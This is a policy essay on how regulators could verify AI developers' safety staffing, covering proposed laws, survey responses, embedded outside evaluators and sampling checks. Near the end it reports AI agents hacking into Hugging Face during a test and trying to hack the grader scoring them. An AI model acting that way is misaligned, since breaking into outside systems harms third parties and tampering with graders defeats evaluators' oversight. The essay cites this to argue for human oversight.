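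As a second check, the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its access. The government could order extra assessments and revoke the verifier's licence, which would give the verifier a reason to be honest even though the developer pays it.

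Large developers would also have to give the government the names of three contacts, one of whom would receive inquiries under the Act. An official could easily check that this person exists by phoning them. However, the contact could be a lawyer who does no safety work, so the list would not be evidence that anyone holds a safety post. False information in this filing would cost the developer $10,000 for each day of noncompliance, or $3.65 million over a year.

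The bill separately forbids developers from making knowingly false statements in the reports they publish with new models. This ban applies to the subjects the reports must cover, such as risk assessments and the use of outside evaluators. Team size is not on that list, so a developer that overstated it might escape this penalty. Adding staffing to the list would be a simple way to make a false number punishable.

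*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes a more ambitious proposal. Every covered developer would have to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework. Government teams would examine developers' safety practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Private verifiers could help later, and developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, similar to the central pool that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment.

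ARI's proposal sets no minimum number of safety staff, but part of it could work like one. Developers would have to report every quarter on how much AI systems were automating their research, including the share of the systems' output that a person had examined. They would also have to show that each supervisor's workload was small enough to allow a proper assessment.

This could reveal a shortage. Suppose a company's AI systems produce 10,000 pieces of research work a day, and a proper review of each takes five minutes. Twenty reviewers working eight hours could examine 1,920 of them, or about 19 percent. Reviewing everything would take about 104 people. If the company reported that its 20 reviewers examined everything, the regulator would know that the reviews were much shorter than five minutes or that the report was wrong.

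ARI would rely mainly on measures that an auditor can check, such as the share of a company's computing power used for autonomous research. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work their AI systems had done, would only supplement these. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements but would be protected if they corrected an error in good faith. This balance seems sensible, because punishing corrections would encourage companies to leave mistakes in place.

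The proposals differ in whom they cover. A company that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and had $100 million in revenue would not be a large developer under California's rules. It would be one under the FRONTIER Act if its models were big enough, because the bill requires $50 million in revenue over three years along with $1 billion in AI spending. ARI's proposal has no revenue test. Spending seems a better basis for safety requirements than sales, because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers.

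Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. The White House reached an accord with developers in September 2026, but it is voluntary, so regulators can't fine a company for breaking it.

### Counting safety staff from outside

Since no law requires developers to report how many safety staff they have, outsiders have tried to count them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. She argued that investment in their jobs was tiny compared with the money going into more powerful models.

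An informal count in September 2025 put the number of people working on AI safety worldwide at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, including those at universities, charities and government bodies. About 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar matters. The count included 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Its compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

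Readers quickly found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at an academic centre listed as having 10 people estimated that 18 people there did technical safety work. Someone at another centre, listed as having 25, thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. The first reader also pointed out that the list counted people at organisations known for AI safety, so it left out people doing similar work elsewhere.

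The main difficulty is deciding who counts as safety staff. For example, a company of 4,000 people might employ 40 researchers studying how to control future AI systems, 60 engineers building filters against misuse, 30 security specialists and 10 policy experts. It could truthfully claim anywhere from 40 to 140 safety staff, or 1 to 3.5 percent of its workforce, and would probably cite a higher figure than its critics would.

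Dividing one outside estimate of safety staff by another can give a meaningless result if the two cover different roles. For example, if last year's estimate included only researchers and this year's also includes engineers who build filters, safety staff could appear to more than double without anyone being hired.

Job advertisements don't solve this problem. A new employee may replace someone who has left, and a company can hire several people through one advertisement or take it down without hiring anybody. Advertisements are more useful for learning what the company means by a safety job, because they usually describe the work.

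These counts are reasonable evidence that specialists number in the hundreds or low thousands rather than the tens of thousands. They are not precise enough to rank companies or to detect a one-fifth cut to one company's safety team.

### What five companies told the Future of Life Institute

One way to get better numbers is to ask the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, emailed a survey to nine of them on 20 April 2026 and used the answers, along with public information, in its index. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

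The survey asked each company to list its technical safety teams, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. Companies were to count each person only once, under their main team, and to distinguish work on the safety of current products from longer-term research. This well-designed question avoids several of the ambiguities in outside counts.

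Only one company gave a number. The table compares the answers to this question with the answers to a question about emergencies. One option in the emergency question was a documented response plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster.

| Company | Overall grade | Size of technical safety teams | Plan with named commander and 24-hour roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Named teams but gave no number | Chose "other" and linked to documents |
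| OpenAI | C | Named teams and two leaders but gave no number | Chose "other" and described its arrangements |
| Google DeepMind | C | No answer shown | No answer shown |
| Meta | D+ | Named teams but gave no number | No answer shown |
| Z.ai | D- | "10+" | Selected the option |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | F | Did not return the survey | Did not return the survey |

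Five of the nine companies replied to the survey, but only one, Z.ai, gave a useful answer on team size. Its answer, "10+", is only a minimum. Z.ai described the team's work as immediate product safety, so the figure may not include anyone doing longer-term research.

Companies had little reason to give a number. They could skip any survey question, and they were told not to share confidential information and that the institute would publish all responses in full. A small number could embarrass a company, and competitors might learn something about its plans from a large one. TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, raised a similar worry about legislation when it objected that the disclosure rules in SB 53 could expose trade secrets. A regulator could reduce this concern by collecting staff numbers confidentially and publishing only a total for the industry.

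The answers on emergencies are hard to compare because a single option combined a documented plan, a threshold for using it, a named commander and a 24-hour roster. A company with only three of these could not honestly select it. OpenAI wrote that it had formal response plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. Separate questions about each item would have shown whether OpenAI has everything in the option under different names or has rotations that don't cover every hour.

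Z.ai selected this option and the four others on the list, including a full emergency drill in the past year. It still received a D- overall and an F for governance and accountability. These results may be consistent, because a company can have a good emergency roster without publishing a safety framework, and Z.ai said in the survey that it had not published one. The index's reviewers credited the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure".

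However, the survey included no proof of the roster. A continuous watch takes just over four full-time people, a large part of a team of ten. If people can be on call from home, or if staff from other teams take turns, ten would be plenty. Someone would have to see the roster to know which arrangement Z.ai has.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. This also affects other answers. For example, Google DeepMind reported that it had fully implemented its safety framework, while OpenAI reported that it was still implementing its own. Both companies received a C, though OpenAI's underlying score was slightly higher. OpenAI may have more left to implement, or it may have judged itself by a stricter standard.

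Publishing the responses in full lets readers find mistakes. In one question about model testing, the answer in OpenAI's column discusses "3.1 Pro", a Google model, and matches Google DeepMind's answer almost word for word. The institute seems to have copied the text into the wrong column. Readers can spot this error from the model's name, but probably nobody outside the two companies would notice a team size copied into the wrong column.

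All five companies that replied scored higher than the four that didn't, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 on a scale of about four. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. Answering may also raise a company's score, because it gives the reviewers more evidence and because taking part in the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it sent no response. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but the company could have one that it chose not to describe.

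Some critics distrust the grades for other reasons. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. These objections matter to whether a company deserved a C or a D, but they have little bearing on the missing staff numbers, because the companies filled in the survey themselves.

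One survey question was whether the company's whistleblowing policy covers reports of misleading statements about AI capabilities or of differences between public claims and internal practice. A report that a company had exaggerated the size of its safety team would fall into this category. Anthropic and Meta answered that their policies cover it. OpenAI selected the other four kinds of concern on the list but not this one. An OpenAI employee might still be protected if the exaggeration broke the law or the company's safety framework, since its policy covers both kinds of violation.

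### Promises that outsiders could not check

Companies have also promised resources to their safety teams. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to a new team studying how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, so even a large team may achieve little without it.

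Checking this pledge required information that only OpenAI had: how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how much the team used and which experiments counted towards the total.

The pledge also referred to a fixed amount, which would become a smaller share as the company's computing power grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and 1,000 units four years later. The pledged fifth would be 20 units, or 2 percent of the later total. Someone who remembered only "20 percent for safety" might expect the team to have 200 units.

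OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. That doesn't show how much safety work stopped, because some members could have continued the same research in other teams. To find out, a regulator would need to track how much time each former member still spent on safety work.

In its 2026 survey response, OpenAI listed eight areas of technical safety work under two leaders. In the previous year's informal count, the company had 15 technical safety staff, about two for each area. That seems low, so the count may have missed people, or the same people may work in several areas. OpenAI gave no number that would show which is true, and outsiders can't tell whether it has more or fewer safety researchers than before it closed the 2023 team.

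A company can also change a promise before anyone tests it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of a significant change to its framework. A regulator would then at least learn that a promise about staff or computing power had changed, but the company could still weaken it.

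Promises of money can be easier to check if they specify what the money is for. OpenAI said in its survey response that its nonprofit foundation had committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society resilient to AI. In March 2026, the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within 12 months, with AI resilience as a core focus. An auditor with access to the foundation's accounts could confirm in 2027 whether it had invested the $1 billion. But OpenAI's description of the promise includes no minimum for AI resilience, so the auditor could not determine whether the foundation had spent enough on it.

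## Designing a staffing check for an AI developer

A law could require AI developers to employ safety staff, but regulators couldn't use some of the checks that work for nursing homes. Safety researchers don't need a licence, so a regulator can't look them up in a registry. They don't work in shifts, so time-clock records wouldn't show whether a post was filled on a given day. Their payroll records, like those of other salaried staff, don't show what they worked on. There is also no agreed line between safety research and product work.

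The regulator's main advantage is that there are few companies to check. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) put the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Unlike CMS, which must choose which nursing homes to examine closely, a regulator with five developers could check every required post at all of them several times a year.

A legislator could require a named safety officer, someone on call at all hours to handle incidents, or a minimum share of technical staff working on safety. Each requirement needs a different check.

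### A named safety officer

The law could require each developer to employ a full-time chief safety officer with no responsibility for products or sales. It should also specify the officer's powers, such as delaying any training run or release for 14 days while the board considers an objection. Otherwise a developer could comply by appointing someone its executives ignore.

The developer's return would give the officer's name, start date, manager, deputy and other duties, and the developer would have to report a vacancy within days. The regulator could compare the return with:

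- the organisation chart, to see whom the officer reports to and how many people she manages;
- her contract and bonus terms, to see whether she earns more when a model comes out on time;
- minutes and messages from recent releases, to see what she advised and what the company did.

An inspector could question the officer the way inspectors question an infection-control nurse, by asking for her notes on a recent release and then asking two engineers who has the power to stop a training run. A drill would test her power directly. On a day the inspector chooses, the officer would order a halt to a small training run, and the inspector would watch whether the engineers obey her or phone someone else first.

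A company is most likely to evade the requirement by naming someone who holds the post only on paper, such as a company lawyer who already has a full-time job. The interview and the notes should reveal this. An officer who has never objected to a release is harder to judge, because she may be timid or the company may have fixed every problem before the final decision. Her earlier messages to the engineers should help show which explanation is right.

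### Someone on call at all hours

AI models can cause harm before a company releases them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in 2026, OpenAI's internal AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A rule on staff cover for incidents should therefore apply to training and internal use as well as to products on sale.

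The rule might require the developer to have a trained employee on duty at all hours who can respond to an alert within 15 minutes and shut down any of its models without asking permission. Each quarter, the developer would file its duty roster and list any hours without cover. The regulator could check the roster against on-call payments, the log of alerts and replies, and the list of employees whose accounts allow them to shut down a model.

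The regulator can test this kind of cover by phone, which is much cheaper than a visit. As with random visits, 22 calls at random hours have a 90 percent chance of finding a gap that occurs 10 percent of the time. For five developers, that is only 110 calls a year.

Some drills should end with the employee shutting down a harmless test model, because a prompt reply doesn't prove that someone is ready to act. The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom could answer their radios. Since a phone can fail, one missed call isn't proof of a violation, but it gives the regulator a reason to examine that week's log.

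A developer might try to save money by rostering people who can answer the phone but can't shut anything down, which the list of account permissions would expose. It might also put one engineer on three rosters at once, which comparing the rosters would expose. If it has software acknowledge the alerts, response times could reveal this, because software probably replies within a second or two at any time of night and people don't.

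### A minimum share of technical staff

A law might instead require that 5 percent of a developer's technical staff, measured in full-time equivalents, work on safety. The law would first have to define safety work, perhaps as work whose main purpose is to find, measure or reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by the developer's models.

Under that definition, tests for dangerous capabilities would count, as would research on alignment, which means getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. Making a chatbot more polite would not count. Building filters against misuse and protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft are borderline cases. The regulator should decide such cases and publish its decisions before anyone starts counting staff.

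The return would have one line for each person the developer counts, with a code number instead of a name, the person's team and job, and the share of the quarter he or she spent on safety. It would also give the total number of technical staff and the job titles included in that total. Several records could support these entries, though none is enough alone:

| Record | What it can show | Its weakness |
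|---|---|---|
| Organisation chart | The person's team and manager | A product team can move into the safety department without changing its work |
| Pay records | That the person works there, and in what job | The salary is the same whatever the work |
| Project allocation | Which project's budget pays for the person's time | Managers may fill it in from memory, or to meet the quota |
| Code and documents | What the person worked on, and when | Senior staff may write little, and AI systems can write under a person's account |
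| Duty rosters | Who takes turns monitoring models | A turn may take only an hour a week |

On a visit, the inspector should pick people at random from the safety list and ask them privately what they finished last month and who sets their priorities. An engineer on the list who gets her tasks from a product manager is probably doing product work.

The obvious way to evade this rule is to relabel product staff, and even an honest announcement can leave many questions unanswered. For example, InfoCom's Greek news article *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical employees have taken on work in alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. It also reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, partly to improve the model's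 alignment.

The delay makes it more believable that the staff really moved. But the figures don't show how many work on safety full-time, how many were already doing something similar, or how many will go back to their old teams once training starts. A regulator that received quarterly returns could find out by tracking the same people from autumn to spring.

### Checking a claim of 180 safety staff

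Suppose a developer has 3,000 technical staff, so a 5 percent rule requires 150 FTE on safety. It reports 180 FTE, listing 180 people as working on safety full-time. The regulator picks 60 of them at random and examines their records:

| What the records show | People in the sample | FTE in the sample | Estimated FTE among all 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time on safety | 42 | 42 | 126 |
| Half-time on safety | 12 | 6 | 18 |
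| No safety work | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 48 | 144 |

On average, people in the sample spend 80 percent of their time on safety, and 80 percent of 180 is 144. That is below the minimum, but the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

1.96 × 180 × (0.334 ÷ √60) × √(1 − 60/180) ≈ 12

Here 0.334 is the standard deviation of the shares of time in the sample. The last square root reduces the margin because the regulator has checked a third of the list.

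The true figure is therefore likely to be between 132 and 156 FTE. Since 150 is within that range, the sample can't show whether the developer complies. Checking 120 people instead of 60 would reduce the margin to about 6, but if the average stayed the same, 150 would still be at the top of the range.

The regulator should therefore check everyone on the list. The 60 people already checked provide 48 FTE, so the other 120 must provide 102, which requires them to spend an average of 85 percent of their time on safety. At two hours per person, the remaining checks would take 240 hours, or six weeks for one reviewer.

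A sample would have been enough if the claim had been further from the minimum. If the developer had listed 220 people and the sample had given the same results, the estimate would have been 176 FTE, give or take 16, and the developer would clearly have passed.

A full check removes sampling error, but people can still disagree about what counts as safety work. Suppose the check finds 146 FTE but excludes ten engineers who build filters against misuse full-time. Including them would bring the total to 156. If the regulator had not decided beforehand whether building filters counts, the developer could fairly dispute a fine.

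The developer can also reduce the requirement by reclassifying staff. If it reclassifies 400 engineers as "operations", it has 2,600 technical staff and needs only 130 FTE, so it would pass with 144. The regulator should compare the list of technical jobs with the previous quarter's and ask about any group that was removed.

The sample also suggests why the claim was wrong. About half of the estimated excess of 36 FTE comes from counting half-time staff as full-time, which could be a misreading of the form. The other half comes from about 18 people who do no safety work. Without them, the developer would have reported 162 FTE and still seemed to comply. The regulator should find out who put these people on the list. A message asking managers to find 20 more names would be strong evidence of a deliberately false return, while an outdated team list would suggest carelessness.

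### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have promised outsiders some of the access that these checks would need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving "embedded evaluators" ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their tasks include checking whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators the same access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

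Amodei's proposal would give evaluators desks, badges, company computers and direct access to employees, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the evaluators' reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

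Anthropic began carrying out its promise within weeks. By 15 October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

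Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic directly pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and Tom's Guide reported that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

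Even when an evaluator has as much access as METR had, the public may not see the evidence. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

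OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and it gives each one the access its evaluation needs. Apollo will have six people there for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the access falls short of Altman's promise. That criticism seems fair, because an employee's access doesn't normally depend on what they are investigating that month.

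### Whether those evaluators could verify staffing

The assessments announced so far cover models, training and safeguards, but not staff numbers. If a developer made a commitment about staffing, checking it would fit the role Amodei described.

METR's team could probably do much of the work with the access it has. People with access like an employee's can usually look up colleagues, read project documents and ask people what they are working on. They usually can't see pay records or personnel files, so the developer would have to add those to the agreement.

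The evaluators should also pick names from the list at random and interview those people without a manager present. METR proposed in October that developers should allow private staff interviews. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Key employees are the wrong people to interview for a staffing check because they are the least likely to be on the list by mistake.

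Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how the terms of access could limit what an outside checker can publish. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose five people listed as safety staff told Apollo that they worked on products. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo would need independent evidence, such as project records, before it could publish the claim. It could still report that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions, which would be a useful warning to a regulator but wouldn't prove a violation.

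Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security specialist who argued that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He may be right about the models, training runs and incidents that METR has to examine, but checking a list of 180 people is a much smaller job. At two hours per person on the list, it would take 360 hours, or 60 hours for each of the six. That would still leave METR less time to examine the models, so a regulator would do better to have ordinary auditors check the payroll and project records and to ask METR only about disputed cases.

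All of this access is voluntary, and the developers choose their evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a federal law. If Congress agreed, it could let the evaluators see staffing records too and require them to report to a regulator as well as to the public.

### Objections to staffing rules for AI developers

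Many people would object that a headcount is a poor measure of safety. A company could employ 150 excellent researchers and still leave one system unmonitored. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs.

This is a good argument against the 5 percent rule, since a legislator would have little evidence for choosing 5 percent rather than 3 or 10. It is much weaker against the other two rules, because someone has to be able to stop a release or shut down a model, and a regulator can test whether that person exists. A cautious legislator could start with the officer and on-call rules and require developers to report their share of safety staff without setting a minimum. The reports would provide some evidence for choosing a minimum later, and developers would have less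 reason to inflate them in the meantime.

A second worry is that companies will meet quotas by relabelling existing posts. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz similarly thinks a determined company could easily game risk reports. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's law alongside its own policy, and concludes that companies will write one version for the law and another "for real" if they have to.

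The regulator can ask for the documents the company uses to run itself, such as budgets and hiring plans, and compare them with its staffing return. If the company budgets for 120 safety researchers but reports 180, it has to explain the other 60. This check would still miss some relabelling, because a manager can honestly describe many borderline jobs as either safety work or other work.

Developers would also worry about secrets. CNA reported that intellectual property was already a key sticking point in talks between developers and evaluators.

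A staffing check needs much less detail than an assessment of a model. An inspector can read the project records at the company's office and take away only the totals. Khan recommends that developers file confidential, unredacted versions of their published safety reports with a regulator, which can then check that the public versions are complete. Staffing returns could be filed the same way, with a single number as the public version.

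Employees have their own reasons to object, since the check uses records of what they wrote and when. Replacing names with code numbers helps, but in a team of three a job title may be enough to identify someone. The inspector should read only work records, not private messages, and delete the individual entries once any dispute is over. The company should tell its staff about the check beforehand.

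The last objection is that regulators lack the necessary expertise. The US government's main body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) considers this too little to assess models systematically and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

Staffing checks would add little to that burden. If five developers each listed 180 people, spending two hours checking each person would take 1,800 hours, about one person's working year. At a hypothetical $250,000, that reviewer would cost less than 2 percent of CAISI's current budget. Most of the work requires an auditor, though someone with technical knowledge would have to judge the borderline cases.

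The government could also leave the checks to private firms. Sexton warns that verifiers paid by the companies they audit could become rubber stamps. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the work at first, because no independent market for it exists yet. Khan suggests that with so few developers, having the government do the assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry to do them. Khan's suggestion seems right for something as small as a staffing check.

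### Whether AI systems count as safety staff

Developers increasingly use AI systems to do research, so a company might reasonably ask to count those systems towards its staffing minimum. If 100 researchers with good AI tools can do more safety research than 150 without them, a rule that counts only people would penalise the more productive company.

The systems' work is hard to convert into full-time equivalents. A developer could meet a minimum of 150 with 75 people by claiming that AI doubles each researcher's output, or with 50 by claiming that AI triples it. METR had far better access than most regulators have when it tried to assess how much AI accelerates research at Anthropic. Even so, much of the redacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. A regulator shouldn't let compliance depend on a number that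 the developer supplies and nobody else can confirm.

Counting running copies of a model would be even worse. A developer could start 150 copies on the day of the count and stop them the next morning. The copies would also share the same flaws, so if one missed a problem, all 150 might miss it.

Safety staff also do work that a developer can't safely hand over to the AI systems it is supposed to be checking. An employee who thinks a release is dangerous can refuse to approve it or report it to the authorities. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. AI systems may still be useful for safety research, but the incident is a good reason to keep people responsible for judging the results.

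For now, the minimum should therefore count only people. Developers could report AI work separately, using measures that an auditor can check, like those in ARI's proposal. The regulator should review the rule regularly, because requiring a fixed number of people may become wasteful if outsiders learn to measure the quality of AI work.

Automation also affects the 5 percent rule, even if AI systems never count as safety staff. Suppose the developer with 3,000 technical staff replaces half of them with AI systems. Its minimum would fall from 150 people to 75, even though it might be developing more powerful models faster than before. To prevent this, the law could set a minimum number of people as well as a percentage, or raise the minimum as the developer uses more computing power for research.
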